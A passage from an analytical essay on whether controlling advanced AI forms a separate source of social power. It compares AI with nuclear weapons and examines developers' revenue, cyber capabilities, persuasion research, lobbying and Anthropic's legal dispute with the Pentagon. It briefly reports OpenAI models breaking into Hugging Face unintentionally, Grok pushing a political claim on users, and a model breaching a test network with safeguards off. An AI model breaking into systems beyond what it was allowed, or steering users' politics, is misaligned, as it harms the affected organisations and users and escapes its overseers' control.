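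Both results can be right, because the studies ask different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helps a state get what it demands. Kroenig asked whether having more of them than the opponent helps in a crisis. The studies also define success differently. Kroenig used an established list of international crises. In *Militarized Compellent Threats*, where he describes his own data, Sechser objects that this list does not separate compellence from deterrence. A state that only kept what it already had could therefore count as a winner in Kroenig's study. That would be a success for deterrence, which Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons are good for. Kroenig's sample is also small, and observations from the same crisis are not independent.

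Sechser and Fuhrmann's study has weaknesses too. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley questioned how they chose which state to label the challenger. He gave the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, where either side could count because the Soviet Union changed the situation by sending missiles to Cuba and the United States then demanded their removal. States with ambitious aims or dangerous neighbors are also more likely to build nuclear weapons, which may distort comparisons with other states.

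A more basic problem is that success rates do not measure how much each side won. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and each group succeeds half the time. On average, the strong states get 45 percent and the weak states get 15 percent. If nuclear weapons encourage a government to demand more, they could be valuable without raising its success rate.

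Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps overlook how governments choose their confrontations. A government that sees a crisis coming can back out if it expects to lose. The governments that still confront each other are evenly matched, so either side may win whatever its arsenal. When a threat comes as a surprise, the target has had no chance to back out, so a large nuclear advantage should help. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), found that nuclear compellence succeeded 30 percent of the time, which is higher than Sechser and Fuhrmann's figure but still means that most attempts fail.

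Governments have sometimes gained from nuclear programs in other ways. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. But nuclear weapons seem harder to turn into other kinds of power than one would expect from their destructiveness. Even the five permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, which people often associate with nuclear weapons, date from June 1945, a few weeks before the first nuclear test.

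### Whether the bomb changed events by itself

The last test is whether a power affects events in ways that the accepted sources do not explain. Mann credits nuclear weapons with the long peace between the great powers. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further, writing that "peace has become the privilege of states having nuclear weapons" (quoted in Cato Unbound's *A More Secure World?*, 2011). That is not literally true, since the United States fought in Korea and Vietnam and Russia invaded Ukraine, but nuclear states have avoided all-out war with one another. The superpowers fought through smaller countries instead, which Mann considers rational for the superpowers but usually not for those countries.

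Others doubt that nuclear weapons made much difference even to the great powers. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, wars among industrializing countries were about a third as frequent between 1815 and 1914 as they had been before. Mueller (1995), who titled a chapter of *Quiet cataclysm* "The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons", thinks the memory of the Second World War and the superpowers' satisfaction with what they had were enough to prevent a third world war. The earlier decline is weak evidence for this view, because it ended in two world wars. Mann's position seems more plausible, though we can't test how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons.

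Even if Mann is right about the size of the effect, explaining it does not require a fifth source of social power. Governments avoided war because they feared organized lethal violence, which is how Mann defines military power. This definition fits nuclear weapons without stretching and accounts for everything important about their influence. That is a reply to the possible objection that the classification is circular because it counts anything lethal as military.

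| Test | Result for nuclear weapons | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate organization | Partial pass | A civilian commission controlled them, but it was part of the state |
| Distinct reach | Fail | They extend an army's reach without adding a new kind |
| Independence | Fail | Only governments have had them, and political leaders could take them from the people who ran them |
| Conversion | Weak pass | They help a state keep what it has more than they help it gain something new |
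| Effect on events | Fail | The effect was probably large, but military power explains it |

So nuclear weapons do badly on the tests, and this result matches Mann's view. It is only modest support for the tests, because most of them come from his own arguments. Still, the case shows that great destructive capacity does not make something a separate source of power, even when very few people control it. If an AI system could shut down a country's electricity grid, that ability alone would make it a weapon, and its owner would have military power.

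### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI has many more uses than nuclear technology. Ding and Dafoe criticize writers who treat AI as a narrow invention like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. For Ding and Dafoe, a general-purpose technology must have both many kinds of users and many kinds of uses. Screws meet only the first condition, because almost every industry uses them but only to fasten things together. Nuclear technology generates electricity, drives submarines and treats cancer, but most workplaces have no direct use for it. A bank, a hospital and an army can all use the same AI model.

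This variety makes AI harder for a government to take over. In 1954 Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors while the government kept the weapons. Congress could separate the two because ordinary reactor fuel is not concentrated enough to make a bomb. A model that finds software vulnerabilities may also write contracts and answer customers, and nobody can remove the dangerous skill as cleanly as they can limit uranium enrichment. A government that wanted sole control of the dangerous models would have to take over much of an ordinary industry.

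AI developers also start out more independent than the bomb's makers were. DuPont had one customer for its plutonium and didn't own the factory. OpenAI and Anthropic own their models and sell to many customers, so no single government department controls their income. AI should therefore do better than nuclear weapons on the independence test, although the power of a company that earns its income from customers may simply be economic.

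Another difference is that organizations use AI every day, whereas nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Most of the bomb's influence comes from a threat that its owner is very reluctant to carry out or even to make. As Sechser and Fuhrmann note in *Standoffs*, governments have rarely attached an explicit nuclear threat to a demand. An AI developer can make much smaller threats, such as closing one account or delaying one customer's access to a new model. The developer would lose some revenue by following through but wouldn't risk its own destruction, so the customer has reason to believe the threat. The limited success of nuclear compellence is therefore a poor guide to what AI developers could obtain from customers who depend on them.

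AI has a weaker claim than the bomb to be a separate source of power in one respect, because it is easier to copy. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed detailed plans of the American plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945, but the Soviets still needed four years to build reactors, produce plutonium and test a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only chips to run it. Chips are roughly comparable to plutonium here, but they are sold commercially.

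The nuclear case is good evidence about AI as a weapon, but these differences make it much weaker evidence about AI that does a society's ordinary work, such as writing a ministry's letters or deciding whom a bank will lend to. Nuclear weapons have never done such work. The fifth-source thesis depends on a developer directing this work inside organizations it does not run, and no owner of nuclear weapons has ever been in a position to try that.

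## What AI capability has so far been converted into

Nuclear weapons have been hard to turn into much besides deterrence. AI developers have already gained a great deal from their models, most of it money, but an oil company can get rich too. Their gains support the fifth-source thesis only if they come from controlling AI and not from ordinary business. A developer can do three quite different things with a model:

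- sell access to it and spend the proceeds, as any company does with its product;
- use it directly to coerce people, change their beliefs or govern them;
- hold a capability in reserve without using it.

Tumin and Edelmann (2025) argue in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* that a forecast in a report has little power until an organization lets it trigger alerts, reorder queues or start automatic responses. For example, a model that predicts which patients will get worse changes nothing until a hospital has the beds and staff to treat them sooner. AI developers likewise need other resources to turn a capability into power.

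### Economic power

Revenue is the developers' largest and best documented gain. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled over the same period, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

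| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating result, second quarter | $974 million profit | $10.1 billion loss (adjusted) |
| Operating result, third quarter | $567 million loss | $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) |

The two companies' figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales of its models as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. OpenAI's adjusted loss also excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With similar adjustments, Anthropic made a profit of 15 percent of revenue.

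Both companies depend on outside funding to earn this revenue. Anthropic blames its operating loss mainly on compute it had to buy at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long-term contracts. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

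Investors are covering much of the cost. Anthropic priced its first public share sale in November to raise $81 billion, as Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The final total, including shares sold privately, was $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That is more than three times the company's revenue in the first nine months of the year. Good models attract investors, whose money pays for the compute that the next models need.

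This revenue is good evidence that customers find the models useful, but weak evidence that developers can dictate terms to them. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have prompted them. A company with a firm hold on its customers wouldn't normally have to cut prices.

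Developers can also raise money on capabilities they have not used yet. The share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors were paying largely for what they expect future models to earn. Mining companies likewise raise money before digging up any ore, so this too is ordinary economic power.

### Military power and intelligence

AI developers have earned little from the military so far. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $200 million would be about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The department later fell out with Anthropic over how the military may use the company's models.

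The models can do far more than these sales suggest. In November 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute and a security firm had spent five months building the network. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find.

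The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to get through its simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

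The conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intruder and shut it out, so the test does not show how often such an attack would work in practice.

This is the best evidence so far of power that comes from controlling a model rather than from money. Almost anyone can afford $168, but ordinary customers get GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI decides who may use it without them. A rich outsider who wanted the version without safeguards would have to persuade OpenAI, steal the weights or find a way around the safeguards.

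But OpenAI has not used this power to get anything from anyone. Its models broke into Hugging Face in July, but nobody at OpenAI had intended that. To gain from a deliberate attack, a company would need protection from the police and people who could use the stolen files. Intelligence agencies already have both. Breaking into a network is military power in Mann's sense only if it serves organized violence, for example by disabling air defenses before a raid.

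The criminals and spies who use AI in attacks mostly don't control the best models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software, which attackers combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They exploit familiar weaknesses faster and on a larger scale. This fits the view that AI is a technique, because these attackers gained a new tool without any developer's permission.

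Anthropic and OpenAI also had a capability that intelligence agencies would value highly. On 5 December 2026, they jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to switch to such standards faster, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

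The companies gave what they knew to the government, much as Mann says scientists do with their results. A company might instead have sold such a discovery, traded it for favors or used it to spy. Spying would have required other resources, because someone who wants to read secret messages usually has to intercept them first. The companies did get a say in the timing of the announcement, but people who find security flaws often negotiate this with those affected.

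### Ideological power

Chatbots can change political opinions, at least in experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those who had discussed it with a persuasive model to a control group.

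When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the model shifted people's views by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at first. In a follow-up of some participants a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained. If the same share of the strongest effect lasted, 16 points would shrink to about 6, which is still a lot for one conversation of about ten minutes.

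Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one percentage point. With the right training, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. This is a problem for the fifth-source thesis, because a campaign could get much of the benefit without the most advanced AI. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

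Effects on support for candidates varied more. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a leading candidate before national elections. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. These shifts are self-reported, and some may not have affected anyone's vote.

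People in these studies had also agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, which most voters have no reason to do. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated in a 2025 paper on the risks of AI persuasion that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for conventional campaigning. But they found that conventional campaigns were much easier to expand. A persuasive model therefore needs an audience, which campaigns normally get from broadcasters, social media companies or volunteers who knock on doors.

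The large developers already have an audience. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people pay for its products. So far it has mainly used this audience to make money. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and by August its advertising was on course to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

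In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, pushed a political claim on a large number of users by bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed immediately and many made fun of it, so it probably convinced few. A slight bias over several months would be harder to notice, and the experiments suggest it could persuade people.

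Even that would fall short of ideological power as Mann describes it. The medieval Church gave people rituals, a moral code and a community, and kept their loyalty for generations. Moving someone's opinion of a tax by six points does not make them a member of such a community. A developer would come closer to ideological power if many users turned to its chatbot for moral guidance and came to share its norms.

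### Political power

Developers have sought political power mostly with money. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Election spending is much larger. In August 2025, a group of political committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who oppose strict AI laws, especially at the state level. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main donors. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which favors more AI regulation.

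The AI industry has had mixed results in limiting state regulation. Much of the industry wanted Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The same month, New York's governor signed a safety law for developers of the most advanced models, but only after negotiations cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

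It is hard to know how much of this the companies' money achieved. Several of Trump's advisers already opposed regulation, and governors often worry about driving employers away. Election results aren't conclusive either, because political committees tend to support candidates who would probably win anyway.

Companies don't need advanced AI to convert economic power into political power. Fairshake, a political committee that cryptocurrency companies fund, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 American elections, and Leading the Future has copied its approach. The AI companies' money came from AI, but their donations are a use of economic power, not of AI.

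Using a model to govern directly would be different. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public contracts. A state agency had built it with help from Microsoft. The appointment gave Microsoft no seat in the government, and Rama could dismiss Diella more easily than a minister who had a party's support. If the system influences who gets contracts, it adds to the Albanian state's power.

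The cryptography findings gave developers some political influence that didn't depend on donations. The US government referred to the discoveries in its announcement of 2 December, so two companies' private research affected what officials told the country to do. Weber attributed the same kind of advantage to expert officials. University researchers with the same findings would probably have had a similar effect, though they might not have been able to make the discoveries without the companies' unreleased models.

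### The comparison with money

Money converts into other kinds of power more easily than AI does. It can pay soldiers, buy a newspaper or fund a candidate. Mann still does not list it separately from economic power, because money gets its value from networks of production and exchange. When those networks break down, as in Germany's hyperinflation of 1923, even people with a lot of cash may be unable to buy bread.

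By the same reasoning, AI's usefulness to companies, armies and political parties does not make control of it a fifth source of social power. Converting AI capability into other kinds of power shows only that people who hold those kinds of power want the capability.

A better question is whether a company with the same money but no advanced AI could have made the same gain. The answer varies among the four sources of social power.

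| Source | What developers have gained | What else they needed | Evidence that they converted AI into this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Billions in quarterly revenue and a high market value | Compute and investors' money | Strong, but through ordinary sales |
| Military | Small contracts, and the ability to break into networks and find weaknesses in cryptography | A government's protection and people who can use the results | Strong for the capability, weak for its use |
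| Ideological | A very large audience and persuasive models | People's attention and trust | Good in experiments, weak outside them |
| Political | Some influence on laws and on official security advice | Money, and officials willing to listen | Weak, because most of it came from donations and lobbying |

Without advanced AI, an equally wealthy company could still have funded the same political campaigns, but it could not easily have found the weaknesses in cryptography or broken into Zero Energy for $168. Control of AI therefore matters most in the area where developers have used their power least. A developer that began to spy on or blackmail people for its own ends would come into conflict with governments that have police, courts and armies. Its success would depend on whether those governments could stop it, so even if developers' current restraint is a choice, they may not be able to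 convert these capabilities into power whenever they want.

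## Whether money or the state can take control of AI

A government could try to punish an AI developer or take it over, and a richer company could try to outspend or buy it. Control of advanced AI passes the test of independence only if these attempts fail, or take so long that the developer can use its position in the meantime.

### What the biggest spenders have bought

Of the five companies that spend the most on buildings and equipment (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX), only Google trains one of the strongest AI models itself. Meta spent about $72 billion in 2025 and plans to spend up to about twice as much in 2026, but neither Meta nor Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, has the best model. On 10 November 2026 Musk said that xAI's Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the International Business Times UK. A week later, the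 testing company Artificial Analysis ranked another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, first overall and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

But the compute each developer uses is a better measure than capital spending, because Amazon and Microsoft build data centers largely for customers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. By Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, the three heaviest users were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which also make the strongest models. xAI used about half as much as Anthropic, so a shortage of compute may explain part of Grok's lag. It doesn't explain Meta's lag, because Anthropic used only about a fifth more than Meta, which is well within the margin of error.

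Laggards may have lacked staff, methods, data or time. Money can clearly buy staff. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed the description. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later.

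People who change employers take much of their knowledge of training methods with them. Companies can also buy data. SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor, which probably gives xAI many examples of how programmers work with AI.

Even a company with plenty of money needs time to catch up. Musk predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but Anthropic will probably have newer models by then. Google took almost three years to catch up, even though it already had its own chips and one of the world's best research laboratories. Its first chatbot, Bard, started badly in February 2023, and its Gemini 3 led Artificial Analysis's ranking in November 2025. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, led the same ranking with Grok 4 in July 2025 and then fell behind. So money can help a company reach the front within a few years, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will stay there.

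A rich buyer could take control of AI by purchasing a leading developer. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and the board refused. Microsoft got further by investing early. Under an agreement of October 2025, it held about 27 percent of OpenAI and could use the company's models until 2032. This gives Microsoft much more than an ordinary customer has, but it doesn't let Microsoft control what OpenAI trains next.

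Control of AI is therefore only slightly independent of money. A developer can refuse a buyer and stay ahead of richer rivals for a few years, but it still needs investment from rich people to pay for compute.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best documented attempt by a government to overrule a developer began as a contract negotiation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives a detailed history in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were already in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

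In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, one on autonomous killing and one on the use of AI with data about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted assurances on both because the company thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and because existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with such data. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

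On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Relations with Anthropic got worse after one of its executives questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but officials had begun to worry that the company might disable its software.

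Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

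Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The administration had apparently dropped the idea of compelling the company, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The following morning, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei about the contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

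### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage one. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

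Lin's findings about the technology matter more for the fifth-source thesis. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or read what users type. The copy stays the same until a newly trained model replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first. Anthropic's two prohibitions there are only contractual promises, which it has no technical means of enforcing.

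The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

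The second law, from 2018, is broader. The majority read it to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive, and were willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble. Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch. The judges answered that it still shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models that "remain trapped in amber". Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that the court noted several occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. At least one case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

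Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive subversion but not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She also pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings can stand because the laws define a supply chain risk differently. Claude remains barred from the Pentagon's systems, but the wider bans do not apply. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) expects it to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.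 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### Two readings of the dispute

On one reading, the dispute shows that the state is in charge. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and an appeals court upheld the exclusion. Anthropic told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so the department could replace Claude with another leading developer's models. Anthropic also argued like an ordinary supplier when its lawyer said at the May hearing that if the model didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

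On the other reading, officials and judges treated control of a model as a form of influence inside the armed forces, separate from owning the equipment or commanding the troops. Anthropic had no weapons and no access to the installed copies, and nobody accused it of working for a foreign power, but the appeals court still treated its influence over future versions as a security risk. Thayer (2026) defends a similar view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

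That comes close to what the fifth-source thesis requires, but the evidence covers only refusals. Training a model to decline some tasks gives the developer a limited veto, which the Pentagon could escape by changing suppliers. Governments also distrust suppliers of other technologies. The United States has kept the Chinese company Huawei's telecommunications equipment out of government systems for years, but that doesn't make such equipment a source of social power.

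A third interpretation would put the dispute under ideological power. The Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* compares a developer's choices in training to a newspaper editor's decisions, and argues that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to change its choices. The comparison suits a chatbot that answers questions about politics, but it is less convincing for a model that helps choose targets, because nobody reads that model's output for an opinion.

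I find it more telling that the penalties did not get the Pentagon what it had asked for.

It wanted to use Claude without the two limits but ended up not having the model at all. Anthropic kept Claude's weights and the right to set the model's limits, and its revenue continued to grow. The government still wanted Anthropic's products. By April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the company's new Mythos model.

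Still, Anthropic owes some of this independence to the state. The Pentagon had working copies that the company could not monitor or switch off, so only the contract and the prospect of a lawsuit could prevent prohibited uses. A government that ignored its own courts could have used those copies as it liked.

### Other means of control

Governments have several other ways to influence developers, and most of them are better at stopping a company than at directing it.

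Export controls are the most familiar state tool for controlling AI. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a license for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. That August the government let sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue. This converted political power into money but gave the government no say over what Chinese developers trained.

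Compulsory orders to AI developers have mostly produced information. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hegseth threatened to use the same law on Anthropic in a way that would have gone much further, and no court has decided whether the law allows that use.

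A government can also buy shares. In August 2025 the United States put $8.9 billion into the chip maker Intel for about 10 percent of the company, mostly by converting grants it had already promised, and took no seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI developer would give the government a share of the profits but not the model weights.

China directs its companies more openly, with mixed results. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried this, but the training runs kept failing, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model.

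A government that can't take control of a foreign developer may be able to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance through the threat of sabotage, from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centers. If they are right, no developer is safe from a determined state. But destroying a data center only denies the AI to someone else and doesn't give the attacking state control of it.

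### What would survive a seizure

Outright seizure would be the clearest test of whether the state can take control of AI. Carvalho notes that governments nationalized factories or put them under state control during major wars. In the United States, a president would probably need approval from Congress. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months. Congress could pass a law, as it did for nuclear weapons in 1946, but the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners, and investors value Anthropic at more than the country spends on defense in a year.

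Suppose the government went ahead and most of the research staff resigned. It would still have the weights, the code and the contracts for compute, so it could keep running the current model. It could probably also remove unwanted refusals, since retraining a finished model takes far fewer people than building its successor. A government that only wanted Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons might therefore get what it needed.

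A state could seize a leading model more easily than it could stay ahead. Open-weight models have been matching the best closed ones within about a year, so a seized model would soon lose its advantage unless somebody improved it. Staff who left could also take their knowledge to a competitor. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

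A state has more options than a board of directors. It can hire from other laboratories, restrict what former employees may disclose, and wait. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union captured factories for the German V-2 rocket, while most of the leading designers went to the United States. The Soviet Union used its own engineers and some of the remaining Germans to launch a copy in 1948, three years after the war ended, and it put the first satellite into orbit in 1957. But three years is a long time in AI, and rival developers would keep improving their models while the government rebuilt its team.

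The staff's leverage may not last. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. If models come to do nearly all of this work, a government that seized a laboratory would need few of the people who built it. The developers would have made themselves easier to replace, like the clerks and soldiers whose work their models can do.

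## Observations that would settle the question

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits both main answers to whether control of AI is a fifth source of social power. To make progress, supporters of each answer would have to make predictions and identify where these differ.

### What both sides expect

The wealth of AI companies would not settle whether control of AI is a fifth source of social power, because they will also grow rich if AI is a technique, as people who sell a useful technique usually do. Both sides also expect armies and tax offices to buy AI, developers to lobby governments, criminals to use models for break-ins, and employers to gain leverage over workers they can replace, so these observations would not settle the question either.

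People in other disputes about AI have also struggled to find observations that would settle them. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) brings together one group that expects AI to transform the world within about a decade and another that expects it to spread gradually, as electricity did. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. They have since started to develop measures that would distinguish the two futures.

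### Where the predictions differ

The thresholds in the last column are judgments, and someone else could reasonably set them higher or lower.

| Test | Expected if control of AI is a fifth source | Expected if AI is a technique | What to measure | Result that would favor a fifth source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate organization | Developers direct their models' work inside other organizations | Each organization directs the models it uses | Whose aims a model serves when developer and customer disagree | A developer gets its way in several organizations for a year, over their leaders' objections |
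| Distinct reach | AI networks have boundaries that match no state, firm or church | AI networks follow existing borders, owners and alliances | A map of who can change whose models | Perhaps a third of the links cut across all existing ties, and they last for years |
| Independence | Seizing weights and compute does not transfer the capability | The new owner hires staff and keeps up | The seized laboratory's lag behind the best rival | It is still more than a year behind after two years, and its former staff lead elsewhere |
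| Conversion | Gains go to new holders | Gains are roughly in proportion to existing resources | Each organization's resources before and after | Newcomers get most of the gains in political, military or ideological power |
| Effect on events | Developers beat richer or legally stronger opponents, and AI rank predicts who wins | Wealth, force, authority and following predict who wins | The outcomes of disputes, holding the other four kinds of power constant | Developers win about five such disputes, and AI rank improves predictions about new ones |

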